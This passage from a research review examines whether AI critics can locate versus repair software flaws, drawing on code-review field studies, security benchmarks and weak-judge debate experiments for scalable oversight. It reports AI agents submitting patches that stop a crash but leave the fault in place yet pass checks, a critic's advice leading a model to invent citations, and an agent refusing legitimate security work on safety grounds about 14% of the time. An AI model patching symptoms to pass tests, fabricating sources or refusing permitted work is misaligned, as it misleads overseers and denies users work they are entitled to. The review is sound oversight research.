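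The misses are more worrying for anyone who wants a critic to check repairs. In 15% of them, the model assumed that a partial fix had solved the whole problem. CriticGPT's suggested repair for the file-path check was this kind of partial fix. In another 6.5% of misses, the model accepted a developer's claim without checking the code. In a quarter, the model stopped mentioning a defect in later rounds although nobody had fixed it.

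### What developers do with the comments

Reports from everyday use show whether developers act on AI comments, which is easier to observe than whether the comments are right. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. The discussion was marked as resolved for 73% of comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67% by Cursor and 55% by OpenAI's Codex.

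Copilot's lead doesn't mean that it was more accurate. Only 18% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects, fewer than concerned documentation, whereas the share for Cursor and Codex was at least 88%. Accepting a documentation change takes less thought than accepting that the program is wrong.

Other studies give much lower figures. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined developers' responses to about 31,000 comments by CodeRabbit, another AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, discussed 7.3% further and rejected 56.3%. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI reviewers. The studies differed in their tools, projects and definitions of success. Anyone can click "resolved" without changing any code, whereas CodeRabbit's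 comments counted as accepted only if they led to a new commit, pull request or issue ticket.

An ignored or rejected comment may still be correct. According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, 58% of the rejected CodeRabbit comments were invalid, and the other 42% were valid but did not suit how the developers worked. Invalid comments were therefore about a third of the total. If the accepted comments were all sound, at least 60% of CodeRabbit's comments had some merit, well above the 36% that developers acted on.

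Cynthia and colleagues looked more closely at comments that nobody had marked as resolved. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 had received any reply, so for the rest there is no record of why. They read 470 of the discussions that did have a developer's reply:

| What the developer's reply showed | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment or acted on it | 114 |
| Had written the code that way on purpose | 112 |
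| Considered the comment wrong | 67 |
| Disagreed with it or questioned it | 39 |
| Wanted more discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to a colleague or an AI agent | 31 |
| Put the change off until later | 25 |
| Accepted the drawback as a reasonable trade-off | 19 |
| Had already dealt with the problem | 12 |
| Dismissed the comment as worthless | 11 |
| Other | 4 |

Nearly a quarter of these "unresolved" comments had succeeded, but the developer had not marked them as resolved. Developers considered only 67 (14%) plainly wrong, and they can be mistaken. One replied "I don't think there's a bug here" to a warning about timing, and the experiments with planted bugs show how often people miss them.

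The 112 cases of deliberate design are harder to classify. In 37 of them, the behaviour the AI reported as a fault was what the developer wanted. For example, an agent objected that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer answered that it was meant to stay until the next page load. The agent had described the behaviour accurately but guessed the requirement wrong, so a question might have been more useful than a bug report.

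### Real flaws with wrong fixes

None of these field studies measures how often an AI reviewer identifies a real flaw but suggests a bad fix. Cynthia and colleagues group comments about imaginary problems with comments that make factually wrong suggestions. In MCR-Bench, 12% of false alarms involved changes that were incompatible with the language or library versions the project had to support, but in those cases there was no defect to fix.

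The nearest evidence comes from pull requests in which AI agents propose their own fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined why developers reject them. Of the rejected cases examined, 5.6% were rejected because the fix was incorrect and another 2.6% because the approach was unsuitable. Lack of relevance was a more common reason, for instance when another pull request had already dealt with the same issue. These percentages probably understate how many of the fixes were wrong. A developer who closes a pull request because it is no longer needed has little reason to check whether it would have worked. The study also covers only rejected fixes, so it leaves out bad ones that developers merged.

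Acceptance rates can hide bad fixes in the same way. Suppose the programmer in the file-path example had replaced the faulty check with `commonpath`, as CriticGPT suggested, and marked the comment as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues would have counted the comment as useful, even though attackers could still exploit the symbolic link.

This is a practical risk because AI reviewers often attach a fix that the developer can apply with one click. Developers acted on 74% of comments about functional problems when the comment included such a fix and on 61% when it did not. The difference may arise because a ready-made fix saves work, because agents attach fixes to simpler problems, or because developers examine a problem less carefully once they see a fix. The study can't separate these explanations because it did not check whether the fixes worked. Tests that score both finding and repairing the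 same flaws are better suited to that.

### When AI also wrote the code

AI reviewers increasingly check code that they or other AI agents wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. At least one AI product had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number reviewed rose from under 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. In 84% of the reviewed cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code, though a person may have reviewed it as well.

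Those counts don't measure how good the reviews were. The mix of comments varied with which agent had written the code. Suggestions to restructure working code made up 35% of CodeRabbit's comments on pull requests by Anthropic's Claude Code, but only 10.5% of those on Copilot's. This may be because the two agents worked on different kinds of task.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that when only AI reviewers had commented on AI-written pull requests, developers merged 45% of 281 and closed 35% without merging. When only people had commented, developers merged 68% of 1,176 and closed 22%. The researchers suggest that noisy AI comments contribute to the difference. They examined the comments on the 98 closed pull requests that only AI had reviewed, and counted a comment as meaningful if it contained words related to serious problems, such as crashes and security holes. In 60% of these pull requests,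 fewer than a third of the comments qualified.

The gap in merge rates could have simpler explanations. People may not bother to comment on a pull request that nobody wants, which would leave only the automatic reviewer's comments. The researchers also did not apply the keyword measure to merged pull requests, so the comments there may have been just as noisy. And 36 of the 98 pull requests had comments from GitHub's security scanner, which is a different kind of tool from a general AI reviewer.

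A better test would plant known bugs in realistic pull requests and have the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one review them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose this as future work, to find out whether a different reviewer catches what the original model overlooks. Paina and colleagues found agreement between models from different companies, which suggests that switching products would help less than one might hope.

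## Finding and fixing compared on the same flaws

Several benchmarks now test AI agents on both finding and repairing the same flaws. Agents usually repair far more flaws when given a description than they find unaided, as the sceptics would expect. But these totals don't show how many flaws an agent can find but not repair, which is what matters for oversight.

### Agents repair more than they find

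For the Active-SWE benchmark, Li and colleagues collected bug fixes from 87 open-source projects and restored each program to its state before the fix. On a subset of these tasks, they tested agents with and without the original bug report. With the report, Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 59% of the bugs. Without the report, it also had to find the bugs, and it repaired 26%. GLM-5.2, an open model, dropped from 58% to 17%.

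Even without a report, the agents had some help, because Li and colleagues gave them a list of files to review, and those were the files the real fix had changed. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 repaired 15% of the bugs when it reviewed only the right files, 10% when the list included twenty others, and 2.5% when it had to review the whole project.

Li and colleagues also compared location with repair for each bug. They counted a bug as located if the agent had edited at least half of the places that the recorded fix changed, and agents were more likely to repair the bugs they had located. But this measure gives credit only for edits. It would record a miss in the case that matters for oversight, where an agent notices a bug but leaves the code alone because it cannot think of a fix.

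*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found a much wider gap, with agents that are now old. It used 40 security flaws in 25 real systems, for which organisations had offered rewards of $10 to $30,485. To detect a flaw, an agent had to search the code and write an exploit, a program that attacks the flaw. To patch one, it received a description of the flaw and had to change the code so that a known exploit failed and everything else still worked. With up to three attempts at each task, OpenAI's Codex, running o3, detected 12.5% of the flaws and patched 90%.

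One of the 40 flaws was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Any user could delete another organisation's project, because the code never checked who owned it. One agent fixed this by adding a single condition to the database command. The repair is trivial for anyone who knows about the flaw, but finding the flaw requires noticing that the ownership check is missing.

Newer agents show the same pattern. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collected 920 flaws that make C and C++ programs misuse memory and usually crash. GPT-5.4 patched 87% of the flaws when it had a crash log and an input that triggers the crash. With only the code, it found and patched the recorded flaw 22% of the time.

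### Why finding looks harder than it is

All three comparisons exaggerate the difficulty of finding flaws. A bug report, for example, usually gives not only a location but also a description of what goes wrong and what should have happened instead. The Active-SWE agents already had the right files, so the drop from 59% to 26% probably comes mostly from losing that description. Some apparent search failures may have happened because the agents guessed wrong about what the program was supposed to do.

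In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) gave three models the reports for 500 bugs from a checked subset of SWE-Bench and varied whether the models also got the location. The models repaired 44.7% of the bugs with the report alone and 52.4% when they also had the names of the files that the real fix changed. Knowing the files therefore added about 8 percentage points, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 lost 33 points when it had the files but no report. The models and bugs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the report seems to help much more than the file names.

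In security benchmarks, an agent that finds a flaw by reading the code gets no credit until it can also exploit it. In BountyBench's third task, agents received the full description of a flaw and only had to write a working exploit. Codex with o3 managed this for 19 of the 40 flaws but patched 36, so there were at least 17 flaws that it could repair but could not exploit, even after reading exactly what was wrong. Its detection score of 12.5% is therefore closer to a measure of exploiting flaws than of locating them. It also refused the work on safety grounds about 14% of the time.

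With no hint, the eight agents in BountyBench detected flaws worth a total of $9,700 in rewards. When they were told the general type of weakness, such as a missing permission check, the total rose to $18,705. Human reviewers also found far more problems when told what kind to look for.

Finally, an agent may find a real flaw that isn't the recorded one. Li and colleagues had experts compare the recorded bugs with the bugs that agents had fixed and backed with valid tests. Only 48% of the bugs Claude Opus 4.8 fixed this way matched a recorded bug, as did 10% of those GPT-5.5 fixed. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 found and patched at least one flaw in 66% of the tasks, three times as often as it found and patched the recorded one. PROBE's agents also reported many real bugs missing from its list.

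Finding would probably still be harder than fixing for most of these flaws even if researchers corrected for all this. The recorded fixes are short, typically seven lines in one file for CyberGym-E2E and twelve lines in one file for Active-SWE's simpler tasks. These flaws belong mostly in the "small repair" column, where a critic that finds a flaw can usually fix it too.

### What two success rates can tell us

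Suppose we know only how often a critic locates flaws, P(L), and how often it repairs them, P(R). The share that it locates but does not repair is

P(L and not R) = P(L) − P(L and R).

The overlap P(L and R) cannot be larger than P(R), so the share must be at least P(L) − P(R), or zero if that is negative. These flaws are also a subset both of the located flaws and of the unrepaired ones, so the share can't be larger than either group. Together,

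max(0, P(L) − P(R)) ≤ P(L and not R) ≤ min(P(L), 1 − P(R)).

Knowing only the overall location and repair rates can leave a very wide range for how many unrepaired bugs were located. Of the 852 Defects4J bugs in the two-by-two table, 229 were not repaired. Based on the rates alone, anywhere from none to all of those 229 could have been located, and the actual number was 112.

Here are the limits for five of the BountyBench agents, if each success on the detection task counts as finding that task's flaw. The custom agents used a plain command line, while Codex and Claude Code had special tools for editing files.

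| Agent | Detected | Patched | Not patched | Not patched but detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3 | 5 | 36 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 35 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 24 | 16 | 0 to 2 |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 18 | 22 | 0 to 1 |
| Custom agent, o3 | 0 | 14 | 26 | 0 |

Based on the rates alone, Codex could have detected anywhere from none to all of the four flaws it failed to patch. The custom agents left many more flaws unpatched and can have detected only a small share of them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the custom agent detected at most two of the 16 flaws it failed to patch, though it may have noticed more, because it got credit only for flaws it wrote an exploit for.

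The two rows for o3 also show that a model that fails to patch a flaw may still be able to repair it. With the custom agent, o3 patched 14 flaws and failed on 26. With the other set of tools it patched 36, including at least 22 of those 26.

### Flaws that teams found and nobody patched

The lower limit is useful only when agents find more flaws than they repair. The best-known case is the final of the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Organisers planted flaws in real C and Java programs. Systems built by seven teams then ran for about 143 hours without human help, trying to find and patch the flaws.

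According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of those. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. The correction leaves 20 unpatched flaws instead of 27, and the teams had found 11 of the 20, or 55%. (DARPA also says in one place that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 they found.)

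These totals pool seven systems, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that critics can find flaws they cannot fix. A flaw counts as found if any team found it and as patched if any team patched it. The totals therefore don't show how often a single system found a flaw that it failed to patch, or whether another team patched that flaw.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the results flaw by flaw. In POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, they identified seven planted flaws that several teams had found and none had patched, which would account for most of the eleven. They also gave the inputs that triggered these flaws to two simpler repair agents, both running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These agents produced valid fixes for three of the seven, so AI models at the time could repair at least those three.

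System breakdowns are part of the explanation. The winning system, which scored highest for patches, was unavailable for every POI challenge. Two other leading systems stopped working partway through the final, and a fourth team had a bug in the software that submitted its patches. A flaw left unpatched because of such a failure counts as "found but not repaired" even if the system's models could have fixed it.

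For seven Java flaws, neither the teams nor the two simpler agents produced a valid patch. Four of these flaws were infinite loops. Given the right input, anyone can see the program hang, but the hang gives little information about which line is responsible. The simpler agents often set a fixed limit on how many times a loop could run, but the human reviewers rejected these patches because the programs had to finish their work as well as stop.

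Finding a flaw did not always take much understanding either. A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and records any that make it fail. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without any AI, on the parts of the programs that contained planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C. A fuzzer is an extreme example of finding flaws without being able to fix them. It produces an input that makes the program fail, but somebody else has to work out why. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang, Park and colleagues give most of the credit to language models.

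Three teams also repaired flaws that they could not demonstrate. In one program, the organisers had put the same mistake in five places in a long function, and these teams patched instances for which they had no triggering input. Some of their systems had apparently recognised the pattern and fixed every copy.

### Following each flaw from crash to patch

CyberGym-E2E tests this more directly, because each agent had to patch the flaw it had just found. The agent first had to produce an input that crashed the program, then write a patch that stopped that crash and passed the project's existing tests. Subtracting the share of flaws patched from the share triggered gives the share that an agent demonstrated but did not repair.

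| Model | Triggered a crash | Also patched it | Share of triggered flaws left unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First 615 tasks** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (in Claude Code) | 18.1% | 10.6% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 30.2% | 20.7% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6% | 22.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.9% | 19.2% | 23% |
| **All 920 tasks** | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 5% |
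| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 3% |

The older models failed to patch between a quarter and two-fifths of the flaws they had triggered, while the newer ones failed to patch less than a tenth. GPT-5.4 triggered crashes more than twice as often as GPT-5.2-Codex, yet it left far fewer of those flaws unpatched. If this held for other kinds of flaw, models could fix nearly every flaw they could demonstrate, leaving almost none of the cases that the oversight claim depends on.

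Some of the improvement may not reflect better repair. Each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes. More than half of Claude Opus 4.5's runs reached the spending limit, possibly after finding a crash but before patching it. The newer models also faced a larger set of tasks.

More importantly, the agents could choose which flaw to report. Any crash counted, so they may have found mostly shallow flaws with obvious fixes. When GPT-5.4 had to patch flaws chosen by the researchers, with the crash already demonstrated, it failed on 13%. We don't know how many of those it would have found on its own. The benchmark also doesn't measure flaws that an agent recognised but could not trigger, or flaws that never cause a crash. An agent might well be able to explain a weakness in how a website handles permissions but be unable to redesign the system, and a crash detector would register neither the weakness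 nor the explanation.

### Patches that only stop the crash

There is also reason to think the last column of the table is too low. Shi, Rheem and colleagues noticed that a small fraction of the patches only added a check at the point of the crash and left the underlying fault in place. These patches still counted as successes.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a patch for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a single array, and the part of mruby that runs the program expects that array. In one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The running program then tried to read an ordinary value as an array and crashed.

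The developers corrected the threshold in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar assignment elsewhere still caused one. Worse, if the first argument was an array, the program passed the check and silently used that array's contents as the full list of arguments, producing wrong results instead of a visible failure.

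To measure how common this is, Shen and colleagues assembled 213 flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code, so that agents could not simply recall the historical fix. Fuzzers then generated both crashing and harmless test inputs. A patch had to stop every related crash, keep the program's behavior on harmless inputs the same as with a reference patch the researchers had checked by hand, and pass the project's own tests.

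On average, the 11 agents stopped the original crash in 83% of the tasks but passed the full set of checks in only 45%. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97% of the tasks and passed the full checks in 59%. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task increased its full-check pass rate only to 61.5%, so budget explains few of the failures. For 67 of the tasks, no agent's patch passed the full checks. A manual review found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed the full checks still left part of the cause in place.

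Most of Codex's failed patches stopped the original crash, and about half of those added a narrow check near the symptom. Others changed the program's normal behaviour or deleted the feature that crashed. Zhang, Park and colleagues had found similar faults in patches for flaws planted by DARPA. Two reviewers examined the simpler agents' patches that had passed every automatic check, and judged 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other to be wrong. One of these faulty patches stopped a crash in an image library but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges.

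PatchBench deliberately leaves out the easier flaws, so its failure rate does not apply to crashes in general. In an older collection of 300 flaws that Shen and colleagues examined, the developers' fix was outside the functions listed in the crash report in 92 cases, or 31%. If the same was true of 31% of the flaws GPT-5.4 patched in CyberGym-E2E, and 39% of its patches for those flaws were wrong (as for the best agent on PatchBench) but all its other patches were right, then about 12% of its patches would be wrong. The share of triggered flaws that it failed to repair would rise from 3% to about 15%. This is a rough guess. It may be too high because the CyberGym-E2E patches had also passed the projects' tests, which would have removed some wrong ones, or too low because some of the patches for easier flaws were probably wrong too.

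It is less clear that such an agent has located the flaw. It has an input that crashes the program, but if it puts a guard at the crash site, it has often not identified the cause. Many of the failed repairs in PatchBench are therefore also failures to locate the flaw. The crash alone is still enough reason to reject the program.

Memorization can also make repair look easier. On the older collection of 300 flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' own. An agent that has memorized a published fix can reproduce it without understanding the flaw, but the memorized fix is less help in finding the flaw if nothing prompts the agent to recall it. Memorization may not have had much effect in CyberGym-E2E, where the models tested did not do significantly better on flaws that became public before their training data ended.

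### When the location is known and the repair still fails

Other evidence comes from telling an agent where a flaw is and testing whether it can fix it. In Loc2Repair, the three models were given the right files and the bug report but left 251, 267 and 196 of the 500 bugs unrepaired, nearly half overall. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o even more specific help, the exact change that had introduced each bug. The model repaired only 39 of 200, though it is now very old.

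These bugs were not fully located, because knowing which file to change is much less than knowing what is wrong with it. Some failures were also not due to the model. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI analyses showing that even carefully checked collections contain bug reports too vague to act on.

Chance also plays a large part in which bugs a model repairs. Al Awad and Ivanov compared each model's results on the same bug with and without the file names. With the names, the models succeeded in 230 cases where they had failed without them. But despite the better information, they failed in 114 cases where they had succeeded without the names, or about one in six of their earlier successes. They would probably have fixed many of the unrepaired bugs on another attempt.

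In the same study, the small models that predicted file names helped stronger models repair bugs, which is somewhat encouraging for oversight. The small models had about four billion parameters, far fewer than the models doing the repairs, and named exactly the right set of files only about half the time. Their suggestions still raised the share of repaired bugs from 44.7% to about 49%. Al Awad and Ivanov did not test whether the small models could have fixed the bugs themselves.

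People also struggle to repair a flaw after being shown where it is. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso had 34 people debug two Java programs, some with a tool that ranked lines of code by how suspicious they were. Only about one in ten of those who looked at the faulty line stopped searching there, although designers of such tools had generally assumed that programmers would recognise the fault when they saw the line. The rest kept using the tool for another ten minutes on average. A critic that points to the right line without explaining the problem may therefore save a programmer less time than its score suggests.

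Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing diagnosis and repair on the same flaws in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* They asked 12 professional software engineers to explain and patch 27 real bugs in two widely used C programs, starting from a bug report and a failing test. The engineers mostly agreed about what had gone wrong. About 97% of their patches made the failing test pass, but the researchers judged only about 63% of them correct.

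Those figures are close to the 97% and 59% that Codex achieved on PatchBench, although the bugs were different and PatchBench's were selected to be hard. But the AI agents often patched the symptom because they had not found the cause, whereas the engineers usually seem to have understood the bug. If so, many of the engineers' wrong patches were failures to repair a flaw they had already located, even though they had the program, the bug report and a failing test.

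## What oversight needs besides a located flaw

A supervisor who sees a program crash can reject the program without knowing why it crashed. Researchers disagree about how much a critic should provide beyond the location of a flaw. Some think the location is enough, because the supervisor can send the work back. Others want the critic to demonstrate the flaw, since a supervisor may be unable to tell real flaws from invented ones. Many who train critics judge a critique by whether it leads to a correct repair.

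### Rejecting the work and asking again

The best argument for asking critics only to locate flaws is the one Leike gave for rejecting doubtful work, that an AI author can usually try again easily. The supervisor only needs to know whether to accept the work, not how to fix it. Locating the flaw helps mainly because the supervisor can then check the complaint and the author knows where to look.

How well such a gate works depends on three rates. Suppose a share *p* of submissions is flawed, and the critic rejects a share *r* of the flawed ones and a share *f* of the sound ones. The flawed share of the accepted work is then

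*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

If *p* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, 15.7% of the accepted work is flawed when *r* = 0.33, about the recall that Pereira and colleagues measured on bugs that people had let through. The share falls to 5.3% when *r* = 0.8, about what Claude Opus 5 achieved on bugs that people had caught. Reducing it to 1% would take a recall of about 96%. These figures are only illustrative, because the benchmarks counted bugs, not rejected submissions, and the 10% used for *f* is invented.

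False alarms waste time and also remove sound work from what gets accepted. If 20% of the work is flawed, a critic that rejects 80% of both flawed and sound work still leaves 20% of the accepted work flawed. The gate helps only if it rejects a larger share of flawed work (*r*) than of sound work (*f*).

With *r* = 0.8, the supervisor needs only about 1.3 attempts for each one accepted, but this depends on the author usually getting the work right. If 95% of attempts are flawed, 81% of those the same critic lets through are also flawed, and each acceptance takes more than four attempts. So for tasks near the limit of the author's ability, asking again is a poor strategy unless the author learns something from the rejection.

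### Evidence that a judge can check

The case for demonstration is that critics are often right for the wrong reasons. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduate students read an AI model's critiques of solutions to maths problems. Of these critiques, 81% gave the right verdict, but nearly a third of those were poor because they either missed the real error in a wrong solution or complained about a sound step in a correct one. A supervisor who checked only the verdicts would have thought the critic much better than it was.

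To test critics for this, researchers need flawed work in which the actual errors are known. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled such a collection. It contains long answers to difficult questions in medicine, science, maths, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts marked which answers were correct and, for most of the flawed ones, what was wrong. A model first judges whether an answer is flawed, then has to name the error, and another AI model decides whether its explanation matches the expert's. These are some of the best scores:

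| Material | Verdict (F1 score, maximum 1) | Named the actual error | Human expert named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Answers to graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| The same, but only arguments with a right verdict and wrong reasons | – | 40% | 26% |

F1 combines precision and recall, so the verdict scores can't be compared directly with the percentages. The last row is the most relevant to oversight, because a critic's review of a program is also an argument about whether the program is correct. When such an argument had the right verdict but the wrong reasons, both models and experts usually failed to say what was wrong with it. Some of these failures may be due to the task itself, since the experts often disagreed with each other.

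The collection also allows a harder test of oversight methods, in which a weak model acts as the judge, a stronger one acts as the critic, and researchers check whether the judge rejects flawed answers for the reasons the experts gave. Recchia and colleagues recommend this test because a judge that relies on superficial clues may do well on easy material but fail on harder material. However, the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and people or models introduced some of the flaws on purpose. A model that had learned to deceive might make different mistakes.

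Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a judge. Weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and grid puzzles. The judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer. Depending on the run, it might also see a defence of the answer by the model that wrote it and the opinion of a critic, which was free to agree or disagree. In three of the five pairings of models, the critic made the judge more accurate and reduced how often it approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

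In the successful pairings, the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, for instance by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the unsuccessful ones, judges checked less once they had a critic to read. One judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because there were only five pairings and the two problems occurred together, we can't tell which mattered more.

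Elasky and colleagues also compared how well each model judged answers with how well it solved the problems. Every model was better at judging, partly because guessing "right" or "wrong" succeeds half the time. But the size of this advantage didn't predict where critics helped. So even if judging is easier than solving, a critic may add nothing for a judge who finds judging as easy as the critic does.

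Requiring a demonstration for every report would be too strict, though. In BountyBench, Codex repaired at least 17 security flaws that it could not exploit. A supervisor who ignored every report without a working exploit would have missed flaws that the agent understood well enough to fix. A demonstration also cannot settle what a program should do when nobody has stated the requirement.

### Scoring a critic by the repair

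The main attraction of judging critics by repairs is that we can easily check whether a revised program passes its tests, whereas the quality of a critique is hard to measure automatically. A critic also needs more than the right verdict to get a good repair score, because "this is wrong" gives the program's author little to work with.

Tang and colleagues built their benchmark on this idea. A model reads a solution to a maths or science problem, criticises it step by step and writes a corrected version. It gets credit only if the final answer is right. Half the solutions were already right, so leaving everything unchanged would score 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 66%, and the other five models between 55% and 61%. These scores were modest partly because the models spoiled many correct solutions, especially on specialist science questions.

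Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe revision with two probabilities: that a right answer stays right, *p*cc, and that a wrong answer becomes right, *p*cw. If a share *q* of the answers is right beforehand, the share afterwards is

*q* × *p*cc + (1 − *q*) × *p*cw.

One of their simulated critics has *p*cc = 0.7 and *p*cw = 0.15. On a hard task where only 10% of answers start out right, its advice raises the share to 20.5%. If 80% start out right, the same advice lowers it to 59%. An author who follows a weak critic's every suggestion can therefore end up with worse work, which a repair score can detect but a count of located flaws can't.

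Xie and colleagues also used repairs to train a critic. It wrote several critiques of a program, and a separate author model, which they kept fixed, revised the program once for each critique. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 if it didn't. Training then made critiques more likely if they had earned more than the group's average. In symbols, the critique's advantage was

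*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *R* is its reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every revision passes or every revision fails, the critic learns nothing from that program.

The model writing the code and its critic both started from Qwen2.5-Coder. On one set of hard programming problems, the writing model solved 7.9% on its own, 11.8% after one critique and 16.2% after five rounds. Five rounds with the same critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 25.5%, while five rounds of criticising its own work did not change its score. This is encouraging for oversight, because the critic came from a model that solved far fewer of these problems than GPT-4o did. But GPT-4o gained less than two percentage points on each of two other sets of problems, and nobody checked whether the trained critic could have solved the problems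 it helped with.

Two of the study's other results support judging critics by repairs. First, before the reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues trained the critic to imitate critiques written with access to test results. The critic became much better at telling working programs from broken ones, but the author's pass rate was 8.4%, the same as with the untrained critic. The author fixed more broken programs but also broke more working ones. Second, when the author saw the raw test results, its pass rate rose to only 9.0%, compared with 11.8% when it instead received a critique explaining them. A failing test may therefore be enough to judge that a program is broken but not enough for the author to repair it.

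Other researchers have used repairs to train critics. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic both for a correct verdict and for a successful revision. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, had four small models each make eight revisions from a critique, so that the critique's score would depend less on one model's quirks. They used a pair of critiques for training only if the one they considered better also led to better revisions on average. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) gives an example of advice that sounds reasonable but does harm. A critic told the model that wrote an answer to cite academic studies, and the model, which had none available, made things up.

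### When the critic solves the task again

The main objection to a repair score is that it may measure how well a critic solves the task. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, the same model writes the critique and the correction, so it could ignore its critique and solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues designed a check for models that solved the problem first or avoided the error they had pointed out. In a sample of 100 critiques, 98 followed the required format, and the researchers decided not to make the check a routine part of the scoring. But a model can follow the format and still gain nothing from the critique.

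One of their examples shows how blurred the line is. Dennis and Edward each mow a lawn in 48 minutes and Shawn in 24, and the question is how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. The first solution gave Dennis and Edward 2.5 lawns each, rounded both down to 2, added Shawn's 5 and got 9. The critique correctly objected to the rounding. The model could have repaired the solution by keeping the fractions, since 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 10, but it switched to a new method, calculating that the three together mow a twelfth of a lawn per minute, and also got 10. The benchmark gives full credit for either method.

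Meta's Llama 3.1 70B shows the same problem in its overall scores. It solved 93% of the grade-school maths problems and corrected 85% of wrong solutions to them. It solved 31% of the olympiad problems and corrected 19% of wrong solutions. Across all eight sets of problems, its correction rate closely tracked its solving rate. This doesn't prove that the model was solving the problems again, because errors in hard problems are also harder to find, but the repair score can't rule that out.

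Using a separate author doesn't fully solve the problem, because the critic can put the answer in the critique. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent running on Qwen3-32B on a set of real bugs. The agent repaired 8.8% of them alone, 26.8% with general guidance from Claude Opus 4.6, and 40.6% when Claude could also suggest specific commands and code. The detailed critic was clearly better by repair score, but in 23 of 50 tasks that Gandhi and colleagues examined, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came straight from its critiques. With general guidance, this happened in only one task. They call the habit "backseat driving".

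The critic that Xie and colleagues trained may have moved in the same direction. Programs revised on its advice were less similar to the originals than programs revised through self-critique, with an average similarity of 0.31 compared with 0.48. On one set of problems, 17% of them ran out of time, compared with 11% of the first attempts. Xie and colleagues interpret the larger changes as a sign that the critic recommends major restructuring when a program needs it. That may be right, but a supervisor learns less from a rewrite about what was wrong with the original.

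The more serious objection is that a strict repair rule would reject the critics that oversight most needs. A critic might prove that a program leaks passwords when neither it nor the author knows how to redesign the login system. The critique would score zero because it leads to no correct repair, even though it gives the supervisor a good reason to block the release. A better critique can greatly improve a repair. In *CriticEval* (2024), the same model's corrections scored 10 with its own feedback and 50 with feedback from people. But the score also depends on who makes the repair, since a weak author can fail even with a perfect critique and a strong one may not need a critique.

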